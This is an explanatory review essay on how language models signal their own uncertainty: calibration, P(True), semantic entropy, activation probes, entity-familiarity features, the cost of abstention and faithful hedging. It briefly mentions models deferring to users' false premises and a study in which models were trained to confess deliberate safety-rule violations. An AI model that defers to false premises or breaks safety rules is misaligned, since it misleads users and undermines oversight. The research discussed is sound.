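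Larger models also pointed out the false premise more often. The rate rose from 8% to 26% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, and from 26% to 39% in Qwen3. GPT-5.2 did so only 4% of the time, in answers that averaged about 45 tokens. A helpful assistant might reasonably accept some of the premises. In one programming task, the false premise is that the two inputs will always be in ascending order. The losses therefore partly reflect deference to the user rather than a model building on its own guess.

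Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found nearly the opposite pattern when they gave reasoning models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it first. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 52% to 18% for gpt-oss-20b, from 66% to 44% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 89% to 88% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not fully restore their accuracy on most tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in multiple-choice tests where randomly chosen wrong answers were planted in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a planted answer, and seeing answers in the conversation made the models more confident, even when those answers were wrong.

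Reasoning may help more when nothing directs the model to the earlier error. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in their earlier replies. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The result may not apply to biographies, which have to stay consistent with their earlier sentences. Chakrabarti ran every model with reasoning switched off.

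## Whether a model carries a signal of its own uncertainty

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something in its output or its internal workings differs between a recalled fact and a guess. Researchers have looked for that difference in several places:

- the probabilities of the answer's tokens
- the model's verdict on its own answer
- the confidence it states in words
- the agreement among repeated answers
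- the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but reading activations requires access to the model itself.

### Token probabilities

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. In a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter, a model that gives B a probability of 70% answers B with 70% confidence.

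The probability a model assigns to its answer is a less reliable signal of uncertainty when the answer is free-form, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might say "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital is Paris" the other 20%. No single wording has a probability above 50%, although all three give the same answer.

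Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated across many subjects, and calibration improved with size in almost every case. Calibration in this format was good even on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

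However, a multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the options. To test whether the models could judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both became much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the token probabilities of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with their accuracy on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from other changes.

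### The model's verdict on its own answer

A second method is to have the model grade its own answer. A researcher samples an answer, puts it in a new prompt with the question, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "A" is the confidence score, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). The wording of the original answer affects this score much less because the verdict is a single token.

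"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, mathematical word problems and programming. Without any examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more accurate than the model's answers as a whole, and the difference was greater for larger models.

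Showing the model several of its own answers also helped it judge whether one was correct. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington), then asks whether Monroe is correct. Including the samples improved verdicts on short answers considerably, but made less difference for long solutions and programs.

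Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models, probably because a weak model's mistakes are more obvious. A model's own mistakes are by definition plausible enough for it to have produced them. Tests that use false answers from other sources may therefore overstate how well a model can detect its own.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict the label. The predicted probability of "I know" is called P(IK).

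On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated and separated the questions the model usually answers correctly from the others with an AUROC of 0.864.

A model could get a high AUROC just by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without having any information about itself. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so general question difficulty seems to explain much of the AUROC, but not all of it.

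### Confidence stated in words

The easiest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which works with any chatbot. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, and it can produce a plausible number without having computed anything about its chance of being right.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) measured models' expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on tasks where they rate texts for qualities such as humour or emotion. For GPT-5-mini, the gap was 33 percentage points on a humour task and 62 on an emotion task. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating stated confidence to observed accuracy, reduced the gaps to 3 points and half a point.

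The corrected percentages on the humour task were still of little use for finding errors. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5-mini scored 0.337 before the correction and 0.235 after it, only slightly better than that baseline. Platt scaling had fixed the calibration, but it could not add information that the stated confidence lacked. These are tasks of judgement, so stated confidence may be more informative for factual questions.

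### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy measures how much they vary in meaning. Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "1932" and "It opened in 1932" go together. It then calculates each group's share *p* of the answers and adds up −*p* ln *p* over the groups.

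| Meaning | Number of answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1930 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1934 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all had different meanings. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "1932" would also score 2.30, even though the model always gave the same year.

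The method detects arbitrary answers, which is what Farquhar and colleagues mean by confabulation. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, for example, have the highest possible entropy for three answers. But a model that gives the same wrong year ten times has an entropy of 0, the same as a model that gives the right year every time.

The method also fails when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, but its answers will nearly all differ.

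Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the same groups but take the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer, which would be 60% in the bridge example. They sampled 50 answers per question and ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence.

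This is surprising, because pretraining only scores individual tokens and never groups answers by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by extending Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining keeps *δ* small. A model that is overconfident in its most probable answer could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. If the model can easily learn this adjustment, pretraining should already have made it.

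To make the adjustment, the model has to represent, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for the capital of France, but not for a mathematics problem that takes many steps to solve. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by training small add-ons to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-ons predicted the answers well, the models also tended to be well calibrated. The link between calibration and loss is proven mathematically, but it is still an assumption that real training makes all such easy adjustments.

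Calibration of this kind did not improve with size. Even base models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, a different task, so the two results are compatible. A small model that is right 10% of the time can be perfectly calibrated if its most common answer makes up 10% of its samples, though it would rarely be confident in an answer.

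### What post-training does to calibration

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which often makes calibration worse. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), whose measurements Kalai and Vempala reprint. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and much worse calibrated after it. The two versions did equally well on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exams, so post-training apparently distorted the model's confidence without reducing its knowledge.

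Kadavath and colleagues found that such distortion can be easy to correct. A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback gave probabilities that were too extreme, so they raised its temperature from 1 to 2.5, which makes the probabilities more even. This largely fixed the model's calibration on three tests.

If a model gives one of two options a probability of 95%, the odds are 19 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 raises those odds to the power of 1/2.5, giving about 3.2 to 1, or 76%. On questions with two options, this rescaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. In such cases the model still carries the signal after post-training, but on the wrong scale. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

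Nakkiran and colleagues found evidence that the type of post-training affects calibration. They compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was badly miscalibrated. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss function as pretraining, so the explanation of why base models are calibrated still applies. That explanation doesn't apply to preference training or reinforcement learning, which reward a model for producing the favoured answer. Most of the miscalibrated post-trained models were overconfident.

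Written reasoning also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On grade-school problems, for instance, their most common answer was nearly always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on the harder set.

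Base models are therefore a best case for calibration. Current chatbots have had reinforcement learning and usually reason before they answer, so a user can't assume that an answer a chatbot gives 80% of the time is right 80% of the time.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many statements labelled true or false and record the activations at the last token of each. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, a single layer provides roughly 4,000 numbers per token. The researchers then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. Running the fitted probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

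Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that simple probes work as well as much more complicated ones. They took the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, which gives a direction in activation space. In three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a score based only on position along this direction had an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a probe using all the activations in the best layer. When they removed this direction from the activations, an ordinary probe's AUROC dropped to 0.499, which is chance.

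Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the signal was generally stronger in the larger ones. The table gives AUROCs for some of the post-trained models, using the average of probes on five layers. HaluEval and FaithDial consist of replies in conversations.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.867 | 0.928 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.917 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
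| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

Lee and colleagues describe the trend as a rise from 0.86–0.91 in models below 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 in the largest, but those figures come from TruthfulQA. The gain was smaller on the other two sets, where even the smallest models scored above 0.9. They also call the increase monotonic, but their table has small exceptions on HaluEval, where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored lower than the 14-billion one.

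None of these scores measures how well a probe detects a model's own confabulations. In these tests, the models read true and false answers supplied by the datasets instead of writing their own, and TruthfulQA's false answers mostly repeat popular misconceptions. A larger model has learned more facts, so a supplied falsehood is more likely to conflict with one of them. That alone could explain why the scores rise with model size. When a model confabulates, by contrast, it usually can't recall the fact that would expose the error.

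Lee and colleagues ran a small test of this with the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B model, using 817 examples from TruthfulQA. On supplied answers, a probe using all the activations had an AUROC of 0.943. They then applied only the average true–false direction from the supplied answers to answers the model wrote itself (447 true and 370 false). The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance. In the base version of the model, such a direction had an AUROC of 0.815 on supplied answers. The direction that separated the model's own true and false answers was almost at right angles to the one for supplied answers.

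The test means that 0.98 can't be read as the chance of telling a large model's facts from its inventions. But a probe trained on a model's own answers might still find a signal in them. P(IK), which Kadavath and colleagues trained on the results of each model's own answers, is evidence that one can.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison of methods. Across the three base models, probes scored about 0.95, P(True) 0.66, stated confidence 0.64 and two token-probability measures 0.53. Token probabilities indicate how likely the model was to write an answer, so they are at a disadvantage when the model didn't write it. The probes also had thousands of labelled examples from each dataset, while the other methods had none.

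### Transfer between tasks

A probe or trained score is most useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, and then on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and programming together. The table gives the AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
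| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The score trained on trivia transferred very well to arithmetic but poorly to the missing-word task. Varied training helped even with word problems, which were in neither training set. Transfer generally improved with model size. Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained score was low for nearly every question, including those the model could answer.

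Probes of activations have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Orgad and colleagues, which found that such detectors do not generalise to new datasets without further training. Lee and colleagues also found that the true–false directions of different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Even after they adapted a probe for Mistral 7B with 500 examples from the new dataset, its AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on that dataset from the start.

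Lee and colleagues think that different kinds of hallucination produce different directions. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different subjects and found that the directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.85. But the halves share a format and answer style, so the result fits equally well with a probe that has learned features of the dataset. Either way, there is no sign of a single "falsehood" direction that a developer could find once and monitor everywhere.

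### How recognising a name affects the answer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers a question. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They discarded the rest.

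They then examined the activations at the last token of each name using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active "features" from a large set. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. The clearest of these were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

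Changing these features changed how often the model declined to answer. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the post-trained version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they altered the weights so that the network could no longer use that feature's direction, it declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

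The features came from base models, which had not yet learned to decline questions. Post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to the new behaviour of saying "I don't know". The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, copy facts from the name to the place where the model writes its answer, and they draw less on the name when this feature is strong.

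Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude, which declines to answer by default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's longer account of this research, reports that the model has circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities and so determine whether it answers or says it doesn't know. When a question names Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities suppress the default refusal, and the model answers.

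A model can confabulate when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name is familiar enough to activate the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal even if the model can't recall the fact in question. The model then produces a plausible answer instead. Kalai's dissertation title may be a similar case, since his name appears on many papers.

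This mechanism would also help explain Bojie Li's finding that models can often name a famous institution or landmark but not the year it was founded. Recognition applies to the subject of a question, and the answer may be much rarer. A model that relied only on recognition would decline questions about obscure people but confabulate obscure details about famous people.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal specific to the answer. They took questions that an earlier post-trained Gemma model with 2 billion parameters had attempted, and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, which is much lower than Lee and colleagues report but comes from the model's own answers. In about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one looks more certain, so a system that used this feature to withhold doubtful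 answers would also withhold many correct ones. The feature is also active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

### Whether models know when they are guessing

Scott Alexander claims that a model knows how poor its guess is, and this claim can now be tested. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that features related to deception become active when a model hallucinates. He compares the model to a pupil who makes up an essay and knows it is a bluff.

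A model often knows when it is guessing, if "knows" means only that something measurable differs between good answers and guesses. Many guesses have lower probabilities than good answers, vary more from one attempt to the next, and produce measurable differences in the model's activations. GPT-4 also rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately.

"Knows" could also mean that the information affects what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments partly support this reading, because the familiarity features help determine whether a model declines. But the same mechanism is a problem for Alexander's account, which compares the model to a pupil who is well aware of not having studied. In the Karpathy example, the model answers because its internal signal wrongly indicates that it has the information.

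Even when models carry a signal that they are guessing, they are much less reliable at saying so than most people would expect. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma 2 model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it had got entirely wrong. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made "yes" less likely for known entities, so the signal has some influence on these reports, but not enough to make them accurate.

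*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides some evidence that models can report on their internal states. The researchers inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model detected it. Models detected the concept and named it correctly, but only in some scenarios. Detecting an inserted concept is also a different task from detecting uncertainty about a fact such as a date.

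The deception features are weak evidence. A feature's name is a researcher's summary of the texts that activate it, and a feature that responds to lies in stories may also respond to other kinds of false or doubtful text. The uncertainty feature in Gemma responds to missing information, which need not involve deceit. Lee and colleagues found that a direction that separated supplied truths from falsehoods fairly well was useless on the model's own answers, which is another reason for caution.

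Some errors show little or no sign of doubt. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time with a high probability. GPT-3.5 was wrong on nearly half of the medical questions where its confidence was about 96%. Alexander's description fits much better in the case where DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, because the changing answers made the model's uncertainty obvious. But it still gave a date every time, even though it had been told explicitly to reply only if it knew.

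## What confidence can and cannot remove

If a model can detect to some extent when it is guessing, developers could make it abstain when its confidence is low. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that removing most errors this way would also discard a large share of the correct answers. "Metacognition" here means a model's ability to detect its own uncertainty and act on it. Their argument concerns short factual questions that a model answers without search or other tools.

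They start from the premise that most gains in factual accuracy came from storing more facts, and few from a better awareness of the knowledge boundary. Google's models fit this premise well up to the end of 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built by removing duplicates and wrong labels from OpenAI's SimpleQA. Yet Gemini 3 Pro still rarely abstained on AA-Omniscience. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is an exception, because it improved mainly by guessing less.

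Confidence can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, as when a model assigns 60% to every answer and gets 60% of them right. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROCs, which measure this separation, and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In another study, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68–0.72 on biographies. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) scored slightly above 0.85 on trivia.

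The confidence a model states in its reply can be a weaker guide to whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.77 across eight models. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would abstain, with AUROCs 0.16 higher on average.

A model therefore can't abstain only when it's wrong. Many correct answers have the same confidence as wrong ones, so a model that withholds the wrong answers has to withhold those correct ones too. Yona and colleagues call this loss of correct answers the "utility tax".

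### What abstention costs

To measure how many right answers a confidence filter discards along with the wrong ones, researchers sort a model's answers by confidence, choose a threshold, and count the right and wrong answers above it. The table shows these counts for a hypothetical model that answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. The model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.70.

| Confidence | Correct at this level | Wrong at this level | Correct at this level or above | Wrong at this level or above | Correct answers lost if it abstains below this level |
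|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 76% |
| 85% | 17 | 3 | 35 | 5 | 53% |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 51 | 9 | 32% |
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 65 | 15 | 13% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 75 | 25 | 0% |

To reduce its wrong answers from 25 to 5, the model has to abstain whenever its confidence is below 85%. It then loses 40 of its 75 correct answers, or 53%. Plotting correct answers against wrong ones for every confidence threshold gives the trade-off curve.

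Yona and colleagues did the same with 25,000 simulated answers, of which 75% were correct. They drew the confidence scores of correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble Nakkiran and colleagues' measurements of real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so poor calibration could not explain the result. The AUROC was 0.71, and cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

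The paper also gives losses for higher AUROCs but does not explain how it computed them. The last column of the next table shows what the losses would be if the scores of correct and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Correct answers lost (published) | Correct answers lost (bell curves) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 27% |
| 0.95 | below 5% | 7% |

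The two columns are close, so the exact shape of the distributions has little effect on the published figures. The model's initial error rate does affect them. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model that starts with 12% wrong answers and has an AUROC of 0.71 would lose about 28% of its correct answers to reach 5%. Storing more facts therefore also reduces the share of correct answers lost to abstention, provided that the remaining errors are no harder to detect.

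However, the 5% is a share of all questions. At that point the simulated model answers only 41 of every 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong, so about 12% of the answers a user reads are false. Reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would take a higher threshold, which would discard about 97% of the correct answers under the distributions in the paper. That figure is less reliable because it depends on the few answers with the very highest confidence. In the first table, no threshold is high enough to reach 5%, since 2 of the 20 answers at 90% confidence are wrong.

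### Whether better probes could help

Some researchers think that a model internally represents whether a statement is true, and that current methods are too crude to read this information. If they are right, better probes will raise the AUROC above today's 0.85. Calderon and colleagues found that models store some facts they fail to recall, which lends this view some support because those facts could have exposed some of the models' errors.

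Yona and colleagues reply that the search for such a representation is worthwhile but rests on the strong assumption that one representation of truth covers the whole range of obscure facts. They doubt this because probes trained on one dataset often fail on another, and because models sometimes give wrong answers with high internal confidence. They also cite an attempt to train models to confess their faults. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to hallucinations.

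A more recent comparison is also evidence against a large hidden signal. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. It compared two ways of deciding which answers to withhold: semantic entropy, which only compares repeated answers, and a probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong. When both methods let the models answer the same share of questions, 31.3% of the answers were wrong with semantic entropy and 31.5% with the probe. A probe that could read a clear truth signal should have done much better than semantic entropy. After further training for accuracy, the probe had a small advantage (26.0% wrong compared with 27.4%). The comparison covers only small models and one kind of probe, so better results remain possible.

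To prevent errors, a probe only has to detect that the model is guessing, not find the truth. That seems achievable for a pure guess, such as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays. Cases where the model has partial information are harder. If training has left it with equal support for 1930 and 1932 as the year a bridge opened, no probe can tell which is right, because the network doesn't contain the answer. How far probes can improve depends on how many errors are of this kind. Yona and colleagues present their limit as a conjecture, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

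### Whether Gemini 4 moved the curve

A developer can lower a model's hallucination rate by raising the confidence threshold at which it answers, but the model then also withholds some correct answers. A real improvement lets the model give more correct answers for the same number of wrong ones. Yona and colleagues complain that claims to have reduced hallucination often amount to raising the threshold.

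Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a good test case because its rate is low. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 15% at 50% accuracy, or about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The next table estimates how many correct answers two other models would keep if they abstained often enough to match that number of wrong answers. The estimates use the bell-curve assumption and AUROCs from the middle and top of the published range.

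| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Correct at 7.5 wrong, if AUROC is 0.79 | Correct at 7.5 wrong, if AUROC is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 42 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 51 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 50 | 50 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably fall short of Argon's 50 correct answers, so Argon seems to be on a better curve than its predecessor. But GPT-6 Astra could plausibly match Argon just by abstaining more, and its net score was almost the same (43 compared with 42). Argon's low rate is therefore weak evidence that it separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than its competitors do.

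These estimates could be wrong in either direction, because the leaderboard doesn't report AUROCs. To settle the matter, testers would need each model to answer every question and give a confidence score for each answer. They could then draw both curves and compare the models at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered. Argon answered about 57.5% of the questions and got 13% of those answers wrong, so that 13% should be compared with the error rate on GPT-6 Astra's most confident 57.5% of answers.

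Even a better curve would not show that a model had become better at detecting its own errors, since storing more facts also shifts the curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two causes by comparing a model's answers before and after training:

wrong after = wrong before − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

"Corrected" counts the wrong answers that training made right, and "broken" counts the right answers that it made wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. Training corrects 6 answers and breaks 2, a net gain of 4, so the model would get 36 wrong if it still answered every question. It now abstains on 40 questions, 30 of which it would have got wrong, so it gives 6 wrong answers. The net gain of 4 measures how much better it answers. Its skill at choosing when to abstain is the share of abstentions that were justified, 30 out of 40.

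When Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to models trained with reinforcement learning to abstain, 84.3% of the abstentions were justified. The original models did about as well (84.6%) when their answers were withheld based on semantic entropy. The trained models made fewer errors overall mainly because they were better at answering the questions. The same analysis of Argon would require versions of the model from before and after the relevant training.

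### Faithful uncertainty

So far a model could only answer plainly or abstain. Yona and colleagues propose that it should instead word each answer to match its internal confidence in it, which they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a set of answers, and 60% of them are right. Abstaining on all of them avoids the wrong answers but also loses the right ones. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns the user that any answer in the set could be wrong.

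*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines a score for this:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

- Confidence is the share of the model's repeated answers that don't contradict the statement.
- Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the statement, judging only by its wording. In practice, another language model estimates it.

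*MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains one plain claim and one hedged claim. Suppose all repeated answers agree that he is an American politician, but only 60% are consistent with 1961. If "possibly" conveys a probability of 60%, the score is a perfect 1. Without "possibly", the sentence conveys certainty about the year, and the score falls to 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

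Hedging every answer equally doesn't satisfy this definition. Suppose a calibrated model is 100% confident in half of its answers and 20% confident in the rest. On average 60% of its answers are right, so adding "I am 60% sure" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated. But each hedge would differ from the model's confidence in that answer by 40 percentage points, giving a faithfulness score of 0.6, and the user could not tell the reliable answers from the doubtful ones.

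Under the basic score, a model that repeats the same false answers every time and never hedges counts as perfectly faithful. To correct this, a second version gives equal weight to each level of confidence. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5 on this version. According to Yona and colleagues, the best current models typically get only 0.5 to 0.7.

They argue that faithful uncertainty is nevertheless easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because it depends only on the model's internal state. To hedge correctly, a model has to detect that its confidence is, say, 60%, but not whether its answer is true. Developers can also check the hedging by sampling more answers, without looking anything up. Turning a confidence score into suitable words seems solvable. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a system that adjusted the wording of answers to match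 calibrated confidence scores achieved a rank correlation above 0.9 between the two.

Models do much worse when they choose the words themselves. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, considered whether a model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedging phrase, then used these averages to predict the model's confidence when it used the same phrases again. The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset, and by 12 to 29 points on other datasets.

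The average confidence also differed little from one phrase to another. For most models, the order of the phrases by average confidence was similar across datasets, but for several this was largely because unhedged statements had the highest confidence. When Liu and Cohan left those statements out, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Such a model is less confident on average when it hedges, but its choice of hedge carries little information about how confident it is.

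### Errors that hedging leaves in place

Faithful uncertainty does not remove errors that the model is confident about. It requires the model to state them without hedging, because the wording must match the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. If the model in the first table hedged every answer below 85% confidence, 5 of its 40 unhedged answers would still be false. That model is perfectly calibrated, but post-training tends to make real models overconfident, so more of their unhedged answers would be false.

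Yona and colleagues also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. This brings the term close to confabulation, but the new definition would lower the hallucination rate without making any answer more accurate, so a model's total number of wrong answers is still worth reporting.

When models can hedge, the reader has to make the trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping correct answers, using the same imperfect signal. This is more accurate than saying, as they do, that the trade-off "dissolves." In the example, a reader who checks all 60 hedged answers can catch 20 of the 25 errors without losing any correct answers. A reader who discards the hedged answers loses 40 correct ones, exactly as if the model had abstained. A reader who ignores the hedges accepts all 25 errors.

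### How readers respond to hedges

One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual statements, not creative work. In a long answer, a model could flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without hedging the rest. This would make hedges less annoying, but the paper includes no experiment on how readers react to them.

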